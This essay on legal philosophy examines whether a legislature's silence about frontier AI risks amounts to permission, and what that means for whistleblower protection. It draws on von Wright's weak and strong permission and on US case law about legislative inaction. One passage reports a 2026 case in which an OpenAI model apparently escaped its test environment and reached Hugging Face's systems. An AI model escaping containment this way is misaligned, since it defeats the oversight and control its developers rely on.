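# Legislative silence on frontier AI risk: failure to decide or deliberate permission

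## The deference argument and the place of silence in it

Legislative silence is the absence of a statute that forbids, requires or expressly allows some conduct. It matters to whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing or danger at their own workplace, because most state whistleblower statutes in the United States protect an employee only if the report concerns a breach of law. One defence of that limit is that the legislature, not the individual employee, decides which risks the public must live with. This defence is easy to understand where legislators examined a risk and chose to allow it, but it is harder to apply to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them), because no statute was written specifically for much of what those companies do.

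### At-will employment and the illegality requirement

Under the American doctrine of at-will employment, an employer may dismiss an employee at any time, without notice or a reason, and the employee may quit on the same terms, unless a contract provides otherwise. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026) reports that every state except Montana follows the doctrine. Defenders such as the legal scholar Richard Epstein argue that the employer's freedom to dismiss balances the employee's freedom to leave. Ali replies that this symmetry does not make the arrangement fair, because many workers live paycheck to paycheck. Since the 1960s, Congress has prohibited dismissal on particular grounds, including race, sex, age and disability.

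A whistleblower statute also takes away an employer's freedom to punish a worker for making a protected report. A worker who is punished can sue or complain to an agency, and may recover money or the lost job. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* takes as the core case an employee who notices that the employer is breaking the law and tells the authorities. In that case, the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies some interference with freedom of contract. That rationale doesn't apply when the employer has broken no law, so anyone who still wants to protect the employee needs a different one, such as the public's interest in learning of a danger.

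No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, covering railways and food companies, for example, and a bill to protect AI employees was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). State law therefore matters a good deal, and California's matters most because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters there.

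California's general whistleblower provision, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (State of California, 2024), is a standard example of an illegality requirement, a rule that protects whistleblowers only if they report an actual or reasonably suspected breach of law. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute, or noncompliance with a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The employee may report to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An employer who retaliates faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, in addition to other remedies. The section does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets.

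The employee need not be right about the law. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a California case in which a jury found for an employee who had misunderstood an equal-pay statute. The trial judge set the verdict aside because of the misunderstanding, but the appeals court reversed that decision because a reasonable belief was enough. The belief must still be that the conduct breaks some law, so an employee who knows that the conduct is dangerous but legal does not meet this standard.

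Two cases that Ali describes show what this means for people outside the AI industry. Catherine Coward had worked for eight years as a nurse on a psychiatric ward in Georgia when a patient attempted suicide. When managers asked her what had gone wrong, she blamed severe understaffing, and they fired her. Her claim under the state's whistleblower statute failed because no Georgia law made understaffing a crime; the court called it a matter of "internal policy". In Ohio, a dental assistant and a hygienist warned their employer about a dentist who often came to work hungover, had struck the nerve of a patient under anaesthesia and had dropped a drill on another patient. The employer fired the hygienist and, she alleged, the assistant too. The court read the Ohio statute as requiring a criminal offence and found none in their report.

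The Ohio women also sued for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, a claim Georgia does not recognise. Judges in many states have created this common-law exception to at-will employment, which exists alongside the statutes. The women's claim survived the employer's attempt to end the case before trial. But many courts find a public policy only where a statute or constitution already states one, which, as Ali points out, in effect brings back the illegality requirement.

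### The Right to Warn letter

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign broad nondisparagement and nondisclosure terms or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

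On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six withheld their names, including four still at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated".

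The signatories' word "yet" implies that the law was silent because lawmakers had not finished their work. A defender of the illegality requirement would ask what justifies that assumption. The signatories made four requests of the companies, and none of lawmakers. They asked the companies to drop nondisparagement terms that cover risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information after other processes have failed.

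### A release that may break no law

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates the gap with a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals on many benchmarks. A routine internal safety evaluation then finds that a user can get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks with a little jailbreaking (prompting designed to get around a model's safeguards). The evaluators believe the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company releases the model anyway, with safeguards that its staff think are easy to defeat, and publicly misstates the test results. An employee who has seen the results reports them confidentially to a government agency, and the company fires her.

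Under an illegality requirement, an employee's protection depends on whether the company broke the law, which Bullock and Arnold call "highly uncertain". American criminal law contains some very broad offences, and after a disaster an enterprising prosecutor might win a conviction under one of them. But the employee has to decide whether to report before any disaster, when her job depends on a legal theory that nobody has tested on similar facts.

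The release and the false statements raise separate questions. On release, federal testing of frontier models remains voluntary. *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the executive order of June 2026 expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that mandatory review exists only as a bill. On the false statements, the employee has stronger grounds than when Bullock and Arnold wrote, because *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act limits that term to risks of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Damage in the tens of millions falls well short of that threshold, although crippled infrastructure might raise the total. The Act also counts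 a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a model that plans an attack for a human user may not meet that condition. Finally, the Act requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so the legality of the release could depend on what the company had promised.

If the company had told the truth about its tests, most of these grounds for calling its conduct illegal would disappear, but the danger would be the same. An honest release of a dangerous model is therefore a clearer test of the illegality requirement.

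The example is less far-fetched than it was in 2025. Sayidali and colleagues point to an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

### The argument for stopping at illegality

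The deference argument is the claim that conduct the legislature has not forbidden should be treated as acceptable when deciding whether to protect an employee who reports it. In premises:

1. The legislature has the authority to decide which risks are acceptable.
2. What the legislature has not forbidden, it has accepted.
3. Protecting an employee who reports lawful conduct overrides that acceptance.
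4. So protection should stop at illegality.

According to the deference argument, if no law forbade releasing the cyberattack model, the legislature has accepted the risk of its release. Under this argument, the employee is free to disagree with the legislature, but the company does not have to keep employing her while she acts on that disagreement.

Judges have stated this reasoning most carefully in disputes over the common-law claim for wrongful discharge. The California Supreme Court's *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992) concerned a sales manager whose employer pushed him out after he supported a colleague's complaint of sexual harassment. The majority held that courts may find public policy only in constitutions and statutes, a rule that a law-review casenote summarized in its title, *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance: When Can an Employee be Discharged? Ask the Legislature*. The majority wrote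 that judges should show "due deference to the judgment of the legislative branch" and, quoting an earlier decision, warned that they may otherwise "mistake their own predilections for public policy". It also considered the limit fair to employers, who can be expected to know the fundamental policies in the statute book, and said the rule "presents no impediment to employers that operate within the bounds of law". On this account, employees remain protected against dismissals that violate those policies, and society gains a more stable job market.

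The argument's appeal extends fairly easily to AI. Safety researchers disagree sharply about which capabilities are dangerous, and a company can look up a statute but cannot know in advance what each of its engineers will consider intolerable. An engineer also sees the risk of a release up close and may know little about its benefits, whereas legislators can hear from everyone affected and are accountable to voters. A defender can argue that if the law let each employee's alarm override a lawful business decision, it would leave a public question to whichever employees happened to be involved.

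*Gantt* supports less of the deference argument than it first appears to. The majority wanted to restrain judges who might invent policy, and that concern does not apply directly to a legislature choosing how much protection to write into a statute. The majority also did not have to decide anything about unregulated conduct, because Gantt won under a California statute that made it a crime to obstruct the harassment investigation. Justice Kennard, joined by Justice Mosk, objected that the ruling on sources was therefore unnecessary to the case. She also thought it was wrong, because she believed public policy could come from judicial decisions, executive orders, regulations and codes of professional conduct as well. On her view, a court could find a policy on frontier AI even if no statute contained one.

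More importantly, the majority's rule was about who may make policy. It told judges not to do so where the legislature had not spoken, but it never claimed that a legislature approves of whatever it leaves alone. Premise 2 goes further by treating the legislature's silence as a policy.

### Two meanings of "accepted"

People who say that a legislature has accepted whatever it has not forbidden may mean that legislators decided to allow the conduct, or that their failure to forbid it should be treated as a decision to allow it, whether or not they made one. Those who rely on the deference argument seldom say which they mean. The difference often does not matter, but it matters a great deal when legislators never made a decision.

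Coward's case shows the difference between claiming that legislators decided to permit something and claiming that a court should proceed as if they had. California has set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, so Georgia's legislators could have considered regulating staffing too. The claim that they decided to allow understaffing is a historical one. It would need evidence, such as a ratio bill that failed after debate, and the discovery that no legislator had ever raised the subject would refute it. That discovery would not affect the claim about the court, which doesn't depend on the legislative record and needs other reasons, such as the employer's need for a rule it can read in advance.

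Even when a legislature deliberately decides not to prohibit something, it may not have accepted the risk. Ali notes that nurse understaffing is not usually illegal in itself, but that patients injured by the resulting negligence typically have a claim. A legislature content with that arrangement has left hospitals free to choose their staffing but liable for the consequences. It would be a stretch to conclude that it also wanted nobody to hear about the danger before patients were hurt.

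The two claims also relate differently to premise 1. The legislature's authority to decide which risks are acceptable gives weight to its decisions. If legislators considered a risk and decided to tolerate it, anyone who overrides them defies that authority. If they never considered it, they have not yet exercised their authority, and respect for it is not enough by itself to establish what they would have decided. The deference argument looks strongest when its user conflates the two claims and gives the absence of a statute, which proves only that nobody enacted a prohibition, the respect due to a vote.

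In the cyberattack case, a defender who says that legislators decided to allow the release must show that they considered models with known offensive capabilities and chose to leave their release to the developers. The defender must show this for the particular legislature and kind of conduct, because a decision about what companies must publish does not settle what they may release. A defender who says instead that the company should be treated as though it had permission does not need the legislative history, but must explain why the company should benefit from a decision that nobody made, to the detriment of the employee who told the government what the tests had found.

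## The difference between not forbidden and deliberately permitted

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission, distinguishes an act that no rule forbids from an act that an authority has chosen to allow. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) called the first weak permission and the second strong permission in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action*. He had previously held that permission is just the absence of a prohibition, but he changed his mind, partly because nobody can list every possible kind of act. New kinds appear as skills and ways of life change, and a lawgiver may then want to consider whether to order, permit or prohibit them. Von Wright's example was that nobody could get drunk before the discovery of distilling, which is wrong because beer and wine are much older, but his point still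 holds. Until the lawgiver considers a new act, it is permitted only in the weak sense that no law forbids it.

### Weak and strong permission

An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, whether or not any authority ever considered it. An act is strongly permitted if an authority has considered it and decided to allow it. Both kinds of permission are relative to a particular authority, so a city council might strongly permit something that the state legislature has never thought about.

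The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin developed the distinction in *Normative Systems* (1971). Navarro (2019) expresses their version in symbols in *Tipos de permisos y discreción judicial*. In this notation, α is a system of norms, such as a state's statutes, and Cn(α) contains those norms and everything that follows logically from them. Ph p is a norm prohibiting the act p, and P p is a norm permitting it.

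- **Weak permission of p:** Ph p ∉ Cn(α). The system neither contains nor implies a prohibition of p.
- **Strong permission of p:** P p ∈ Cn(α). The system contains or implies a norm that permits p.

A lawyer establishes weak permission by searching for a prohibition and finding none, but has to find a norm to establish strong permission. Von Wright therefore denied that weak permissions are norms. In a later chapter, *Norms and Existence*, he argued that commands, prohibitions and permissions come into existence when someone gives them. A legislature that has done nothing about a subject has given none of these.

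Von Wright defines strong permission in two ways, and Atienza and Ruiz Manero note in *Sobre permisos en el derecho* that Alchourrón and Bulygin showed the two are not equivalent. Under the first definition, an act is strongly permitted if it is "not forbidden but subject to norm". Under the second, which von Wright offered as a rough gloss, it is strongly permitted if the authority "has considered its normative status and decided to permit it". He added that the authority need not be aware of having permitted the act, because a permission can follow logically from other norms. Suppose a 1990 statute allows companies to sell any software. It implies a permission to sell a model that can plan cyberattacks, although nobody in 1990 had such a model in mind.

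A permissive norm can therefore exist even if no one weighed the particular risk. The deference argument depends on whether legislators considered the risk and decided to allow it, because premise 2 (what the legislature has not forbidden, it has accepted) is a claim about their attitude. The formal test is still useful because it shows whether any decision they made became law.

### Whether the difference matters in practice

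Some philosophers doubt that the difference matters to the person who acts. Atienza and Ruiz Manero quote a story by Echave, Urquijo and Guibourg about hunters who have always lived without rules. They elect a chief, Toro Sentado, whose first decree permits hunting on Tuesdays and Thursdays. When the hunters question him, he says the decree does not forbid hunting on other days, and that he is not promising never to ban hunting on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The hunters leave feeling that the election was useless, since they can do exactly what they did before.

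The Danish jurist Alf Ross, whom Atienza and Ruiz Manero also quote, had never heard of a law passed simply to declare a new activity, such as listening to the radio, permitted. He wrote that a legislator who sees no reason to interfere just keeps quiet. This helps the deference argument, because if legislators rarely write laws to permit activities they accept, the lack of such a law is poor evidence that they object. But legislators also keep quiet about activities they have never heard of, so the statute book alone cannot show whether they accepted an activity or did not know about it.

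Alchourrón and Bulygin conceded that the two kinds of permission are usually equivalent for the person who acts, but they found exceptions. As Navarro explains, a legislature that bans something it earlier permitted creates a conflict between two norms, and someone has to decide which prevails. Banning an unregulated act creates no such conflict. The difference also affects subordinate authorities, which may prohibit what a superior left alone but not what the superior expressly permitted. A state agency with broad safety powers might restrict the release of the cyberattack model if the statutes were silent, but not if a statute permitted the release. Duarte, in *The norm-based approach facing criticism*, objects that the agency's inability to prohibit the release comes from the rule that higher law prevails, not from the permission itself. That is correct, but the rule limits the agency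 in this way only if the superior has issued a permission.

Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, use three illustrative tax rules to show how a legal duty can depend on the kind of permission a person has. The first rule taxes the worldwide income of anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a twelve-month period. The second exempts citizens of countries with a tax treaty if they keep their tax residence there. The third requires anyone who is exempt for another reason and chooses not to pay to declare where they do pay tax. The treaty citizen has strong permission not to pay Italian tax and doesn't have to make a declaration. Someone who left after a hundred days has only weak permission, because the tax never applied to her, and she must make the declaration. The example suggests that lawmakers can require people to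 report an act without forbidding it.

### The closure rule

The closure rule is the maxim that whatever the law does not forbid, it permits. It appears to supply the step the deference argument needs, from the absence of a prohibition to a permission. Whether it does depends on what kind of statement the rule is.

Von Wright approached this difference through *nullum crimen sine lege*, the principle that there is no crime without a law. One can read the principle either as a limit on the authority's right to punish or as a norm that permits every act the legal order does not already forbid. He called a legal order closed, meaning that it has no gaps, if it includes such a norm, and open if it does not. He thought the jurist Hans Kelsen was wrong to argue that a legal order cannot have gaps.

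He also asked whether lawmakers could close a legal order with the opposite maxim, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. Applied without restriction, this maxim leads to a contradiction, because it forbids both doing something and refraining from it when no norm permits either. A version limited to doing things is consistent, and lawmakers use something like it when they ban the sale of any new medicine until a regulator approves it. The permissive maxim is logically the easier way to close a whole legal order because it needs no list of acts, but lawmakers can still reverse it for a given activity.

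The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that nobody has to enact the closure rule. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, reconstructs his reasoning. Raz accepted that the law is indeterminate where its concepts are vague or its requirements conflict. He denied that there is a gap where the law is silent, because closure rules then come into operation as "analytic truths rather than positive legal rules", which means that they are true by virtue of their meaning. His argument uses the idea of a conclusive legal reason, a reason that settles what the law requires. Let p be the act of withholding the cyberattack model:

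1. There would be a gap about p if the law established neither that there is a conclusive reason for p nor that there is no such reason.
2. If the law supplies no conclusive reason for p, then it is true in law that there is no conclusive reason for p.
3. The law either supplies a conclusive reason for p or does not.
4. So there is never a gap. If no law requires the company to withhold the model, it is permitted to release it.

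Raz's argument depends on line 2, where he equates, in Navarro's symbols, ~LRp (it is not the case that the law gives a conclusive reason for p) with L~Rp (according to the law, there is no conclusive reason for p). Moving the negation turns a statement that the law lacks a requirement into a statement that the law itself rules the requirement out. The deference argument makes a similar move when it treats the lack of a prohibition as acceptance.

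*The Gaps in Legal Systems* (Verenich, 2017) summarises Bulygin's reply that the maxim "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" has two meanings. If "permitted" means only "not forbidden", the maxim is true of every legal system, but only because it reduces to the tautology that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden. If "permitted" means strongly permitted, the maxim is a substantive positive norm that some systems contain and others lack. Navarro makes the same objection to Raz. A tautology cannot settle a dispute between two parties, and calling an unregulated act "permitted" gives the person who does it no extra guarantee or protection.

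Raz concluded that if a claimant demands something from a defendant and no law gives him a right to it, the court should find for the defendant. Navarro replies that any duty to do this must come from a source such as a statute, not from the meaning of a word. Such sources are common in criminal law, and Article 19 of the Argentine constitution expressly permits whatever the law does not prohibit. By contrast, according to Navarro's earlier paper, the Swiss Civil Code requires judges to decide unregulated cases as the legislature would have done. The legal theorist Arend Soeteman pointed out that in civil disputes generally, there is no reason to assume that a judge must refuse compensation just because nobody had specifically forbidden the harmful act in advance. A developer could therefore, like the understaffed hospitals, be liable for injuries even though no statute prohibited its conduct.

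Bulygin and Navarro have the stronger case, at least on the deference argument. Raz may be right that courts often reject claims that have no basis in existing law. If so, the courts' practice protects the defendant, and one has to check that practice for each legal system and branch of law. Navarro also cites a result of Alchourrón's that bears directly on premise 2. In a legal system that is complete and free of contradictions, an act is weakly permitted if and only if it is strongly permitted. So anyone who infers "the legislature permits it" from "no statute forbids it" is inferring strong permission from weak, and must assume that the legislature left no gaps.

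### Freedom to act and other people's duties

A strong permission may still place few obligations on other people. Von Wright distinguished toleration, in which the authority only declares that it will not interfere, from what he called a right, which also prohibits others from hindering the act. A claim goes further and requires others to make the act possible. If a constitution grants only a right to work, employers without vacancies do not hinder an unemployed man from taking a job, so he would need a claim to oblige anyone to make work available to him.

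The Spanish legal philosopher Juan Ruiz Manero considers the distinction between protected and unprotected permissions more important than the one between strong and weak permissions. A permission is protected when others are prohibited from interfering with the permitted act. According to Navarro's 2019 paper, Ruiz Manero believes that judges must reject any lawsuit with no basis in law, and so may not interfere even with unregulated conduct. Alchourrón and Bulygin thought that a judge facing a gap in the law has discretion and makes new law whichever side she favours. Navarro finds both positions too extreme. He argues that they disagree mainly about judges' duties, and notes that Ruiz Manero himself regards the duty to reject such lawsuits as a contingent feature of modern legal systems.

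None of these writers needs to hold that a bare permission imposes duties on everyone else. Duarte would like lawyers to adopt a fuller concept of permission that includes a duty not to defeat it, but agrees that a simple permission does not entail one. The usual illustration is the Argentine jurist Genaro Carrió's example of a boxing match, in which each boxer may punch the other but neither has to stand still and be hit.

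The cyberattack case can have the same structure. Suppose no rule forbids the company to release the model or the employee to tell an agency about the test results, and at-will employment leaves the company free to dismiss her. These three freedoms are consistent. The company's freedom to release the model does not oblige her to keep quiet about it. That would take another rule, such as a duty of confidentiality. Even if the legislature gave the company a right to release in von Wright's sense, her report would not by itself hinder the release. An official who learned of the danger would need his own legal power to act on it.

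Her freedom to report also does not oblige the company to keep employing her. A whistleblower statute would create that duty. If a defender of the deference argument claims only that the company may fire her for speaking, not that she must keep quiet, he is relying on the at-will doctrine. That doctrine has nothing to do with what legislators thought about dangerous models, and the legislature is free to limit it.

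### A scale of legislative silence

Legislatures can fail to prohibit something in very different ways. The cases below concern a hypothetical state with a single-chamber legislature of a hundred members, and a bill that would forbid a developer to release a model if the developer's own tests show that it can plan cyberattacks. They range from complete inattention to express permission, which is not silence but is included as the end point of the scale.

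| What happened | Invented case | Strong permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered | No member has heard of such models, and nobody has introduced the bill. | No |
| Considered without reaching a vote | A committee hears witnesses for two days, and the session ends before the bill comes up. | No |
| Majority blocked | Sixty members promise in writing to vote for the bill, but the committee chair refuses to schedule it. | No |
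| Postponed to learn more | Members put the bill aside for two years while a commission studies the risk. | No, unless they also authorise releases in the meantime |
| Prohibition voted down | The bill reaches the floor and loses by 55 votes to 45. | Disputed |
| Expressly permitted | An act provides that a developer may release such a model once it has published the test results. | Yes |

When nobody has considered the conduct, the company has only weak permission. The committee hearing changes little. Members may have formed opinions there, and one may even have announced that developers should be free to release what they like. But von Wright points out in *Norms and Existence* that uttering the right words does not by itself create a prescription. An actor who promises revenge on stage has not made a real promise. Similarly, a committee member who voices approval at a hearing has not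 given permission, because she cannot make law alone.

The case of the blocked majority is a reason not to read the table as a ranking of acceptance. Its bill got about as far through the procedure as the one that ran out of time, but there is good evidence that most members find the risk unacceptable. A defender of the outcome can say that the members accepted rules that let a chair control the schedule, and that they must live with the results. That may be a reason to treat the outcome as legitimate, but it is not evidence that the legislature considered the releases and decided to allow them.

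Postponement is a harder case, because members did make a decision. They knew that companies might release such models during the two years and chose not to prevent it. Von Wright thought that someone who declares toleration may be stating an intention not to interfere or promising not to, and he suggested that a statement of intention alone may not be a norm at all. Members who wait for a commission's report have shown at most that they do not intend to act yet. They have promised the companies nothing and could pass the bill next week. They also have not judged the risk acceptable, since they set up the commission to find out how large it is. If they had added a clause allowing releases until the commission reported, the companies would have a strong permission for that period.

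The express permission meets both criteria, since members considered the conduct and enacted a norm that allows it. But it covers only the release, not false statements about the tests.

### Why a defeated bill is a hard case

By von Wright's rough definition, the legislature that votes the bill down seems to have given strong permission, because its members considered the status of the conduct and refused to prohibit it. Alchourrón and Bulygin's later work lends this reading some support: according to a note in Navarro's 2019 paper, they held that rejecting a prohibition implies a strong permission of the conduct.

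The formal definition leads to the opposite result, because the statute book contains the same norms after the vote as before it, and none of them permits the release. The practical differences between weak and strong permission also suggest that nothing has changed. If the legislature passes a ban the following year, it will conflict with no earlier norm, and an agency that already had the power to restrict releases still has it. Navarro makes a comparable point about courts when he rejects Alchourrón and Bulygin's claim that a judge who dismisses a lawsuit where the law has a gap creates a permissive norm. The judge may simply leave the conduct unregulated, and legislators who vote no can do the same.

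The vote is also ambiguous evidence of what members thought. Suppose that of the 55 who opposed the bill, 30 wanted developers to decide for themselves, 15 wanted a stricter ban and 10 objected only to the size of the fines. Counting the 45 supporters, 70 members favour some prohibition and only 30 are content with the releases. The chamber has rejected one text, but most of its members still find the risk unacceptable. If all 55 opponents had instead argued that the danger was tolerable and that developers should be free to take it, the vote would be strong evidence that the majority had considered the risk and accepted it, though it would still not be a permissive norm.

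In Congress and most American state legislatures, two chambers must agree to a statute, so one chamber's defeat of a bill is not an act of the whole legislature. The other chamber may have passed the same bill unanimously. The logic of permission does not settle how much a judge should infer from rejected bills, which is a question for legal doctrine.

The bill's defeat is a strong permission only if a considered refusal to prohibit is enough, without a permissive norm, and only if the refusal was about the risk. A defender of the deference argument can reasonably choose this looser test, since he cares more about what legislators decided than about the form of their decision. But he then has to examine the debate and the reasons for the vote, not just the fact that the bill failed.

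### What follows for premise 2

Premise 2 is ambiguous in the same way as the closure rule. If "accepted" means weakly permitted, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 3 fails because a legislature that has merely not enacted a prohibition has left nothing for the employee's protection to override. If "accepted" means strongly permitted, there is at least a decision for premise 3 to refer to, but premise 2 is false wherever legislators neither voted on the prohibition nor enacted a permission, and it is open to dispute where they defeated a bill.

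Logic alone cannot turn weak permission into acceptance. Von Wright made much the same point in a passage Navarro quotes. He asked how one might secure a legal order against gaps and contradictions, and answered, "Certainly not by means of logic." Someone has to enact a closure norm, or there must be another reason to treat the legislature's silence as if it were a decision. Legislators' accountability to voters and employers' need for a readable rule are two such reasons. Both are democratic or institutional, and the deference argument depends on whether they justify leaving the employee without protection.

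## How courts read a legislature's failure to act

American courts often must decide how much to infer from a legislature's inaction. Typically, a court or agency has interpreted a statute, Congress has left the interpretation alone, and one side argues that Congress must therefore agree with it. *Interpreting Legislative Inaction* (Eskridge, 1988) sorted the Supreme Court's decisions on such arguments since the Second World War into three classes: acquiescence, reenactment and rejected proposals. These decisions bear on the deference argument because they show when judges have treated silence as a decision, and what evidence they wanted before doing so.

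### Acquiescence, reenactment and rejected proposals

In an acquiescence case, the court infers that Congress agrees with an interpretation because Congress has not overturned it. *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983) concerned a 1970 announcement by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that schools that discriminated by race did not qualify for the tax exemption for educational institutions. Congress held its first hearing on the change a month later, and members introduced at least thirteen bills to reverse it, none of which got out of committee. In 1976 Congress denied tax exemption to social clubs that discriminate by race, and the committee reports endorsed the IRS's policy on schools. The Court said that inaction is seldom a useful guide but was significant here, because Congress almost certainly knew about the issue. It still rested its decision mainly on the statute's purpose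 and the national policy against racial discrimination.

Eskridge found a weakness in this reasoning. Before 1970 the IRS had taken the opposite position, and Congress had not overturned that either, although a bill introduced in 1965 would have done so. The Court did not explain why only the later silence counted.

In a reenactment case, Congress passes a statute again without changing the disputed part. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and their "political subdivisions" to get the Justice Department's approval before changing their election rules. The Attorney General had long applied this requirement to cities. Congress renewed the Act in 1970 and 1975 without changing the provision, after a Justice Department official had described the policy at hearings in both chambers. In *United States v. Board of Commissioners of Sheffield* (1978), the Court inferred that Congress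 had adopted the Attorney General's reading.

In a rejected-proposal case, Congress or part of it rejects particular wording, and the court refuses to read the statute as if it contained that wording. A 1932 act barred federal courts from issuing injunctions in labour disputes. When Congress wrote a new labour statute in 1947, the House version would have lifted the bar for lawsuits over union contracts, but the conference committee, which reconciles the two chambers' bills, dropped that provision. In *Sinclair Refining Co. v. Atkinson* (1962), the Court inferred from this that an employer still could not get an injunction against a strike that breached a contract. Eight years later the Court overruled *Sinclair* without mentioning the dropped provision.

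Eskridge used a household story to explain why such inferences seem natural. A woman sends her servant out for "soupmeat" every week, accepts the beef he brings without comment, and does not take up her spouse's suggestion of chicken. Anyone would conclude that she meant beef. But she is one person, who remains the same person from week to week, whereas Congress has two chambers with hundreds of members and holds elections every two years. The argument from inaction needs three premises that are easy to accept in her case and much harder to accept for Congress:

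- The legislature that stayed silent is the one whose intention matters.
- By leaving an interpretation alone, it showed that it agreed.
- Its agreement counts in law, although it enacted nothing.

### Agreement without enactment

Under the US Constitution, a bill becomes law only if both chambers pass the same text and present it to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote of each chamber. Lawyers call these requirements bicameralism and presentment. *Toward a Syntax of the Unsaid* (Tribe, 1982) explains that if people owe obedience to a law because lawmakers followed the agreed procedure, it matters a great deal that failing to pass something is not part of that procedure.

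Morrison, in *The Sounds of Silence* (2013), made the objection more precise using *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which he had represented the winning side. More than 200 federal statutes contained a legislative veto, and many of these allowed a single chamber to overturn an agency's decision. The Court held that the veto was unconstitutional because it bypassed the other chamber, the president or both. Morrison reasoned that if one chamber's vote cannot change anyone's legal rights, its failure to vote cannot either. Otherwise Congress would have more power when it did nothing than when one chamber acted. He was writing about presidential power, but Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar point about statutes in 2019, writing that even if silence does signify acquiescence, it falls short of bicameralism and presentment.

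A judge can reply that she is using silence as evidence of what an enacted statute means, not as law. This reply works only if there is a statute to interpret, and it does not describe everything the Court has done, as Tribe showed with the Steel Seizure case of 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman had ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over the steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute forbade this, but in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have authorised such seizures. Five justices treated the lack of authorisation as an expression of Congress's will to forbid the seizure. Two of them, Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson, had elsewhere argued against this kind of inference, which Frankfurter had compared to walking on quicksand.

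The Steel Seizure case shows that legislative silence does not always favour the person who acts. Congress had neither forbidden nor authorised the seizure, and the president lost because he needed a source of authority and no statute gave him one. A private company ordinarily needs no such authority, so without a statute it is free to act, whatever the legislature thinks of its conduct.

Under bicameralism, a legislature's silence has no legal force, because both chambers must pass a bill for it to become law. A defender of the deference argument could instead claim that legislators merely tolerated the risk, but would still have to show that they did.

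### The reasons bills fail

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), listed possible reasons for a failure to legislate. Congress might approve of the status quo, but its members might also be unable to agree on how to change it, unaware of it, indifferent to it, or too cowardly to act. In *Against Interpreting Dead Bills*, Himebaugh (2020) adds more mundane reasons from his work as counsel to the Republican caucus in Washington State's Senate. A bill may fail because the session was short, the committee chairman did not get along with the sponsor, or members liked the idea but not the drafting. Washington's legislators introduced 2,211 bills in 2019 and passed 469.

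Even a long record of failed bills can have incompatible explanations. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), the Supreme Court kept baseball's exemption from antitrust law partly because members of Congress had introduced more than fifty bills on the subject between 1957 and 1965 and enacted none. Two had passed one chamber, and both would have extended the exemption to other sports. Eskridge pointed out that the members who voted for them may have approved of the exemption, thought it unfair that only baseball had one, or wanted to please team owners, knowing that the other chamber would stop the bill. Members of the other chamber may not have cared enough to consider the question. The Court gave no reason to prefer approval of the exemption over the other explanations.

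Opponents can also block a bill that most members want. In 1984 the Court held that a federal ban on sex discrimination in education applied only to the particular programmes that received federal money. Eskridge found very few defenders of the ruling in Congress, but overturning it took four years. The House passed a bill, but a Senate filibuster blocked it. Two House committees approved another, which never reached the floor. In 1988 Congress passed a bill and overrode the president's veto. A judge reviewing the record in 1987 would have found three years of failed bills, much like those the Court had treated as acquiescence in *Bob Jones*.

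A recorded vote can mislead too. *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976) held that a civil rights statute of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in private contracts, and the Court relied partly on the Senate's rejection of an amendment in 1972. Eskridge checked the roll call and found that 33 senators had voted for the amendment and 33 against. A thirty-fourth supporter was on the floor but had agreed to withhold his vote to offset a colleague's absence, so most of the senators present had favoured the proposal that the Senate "rejected". (A motion to reconsider later failed by a clearer margin, 50 to 37.)

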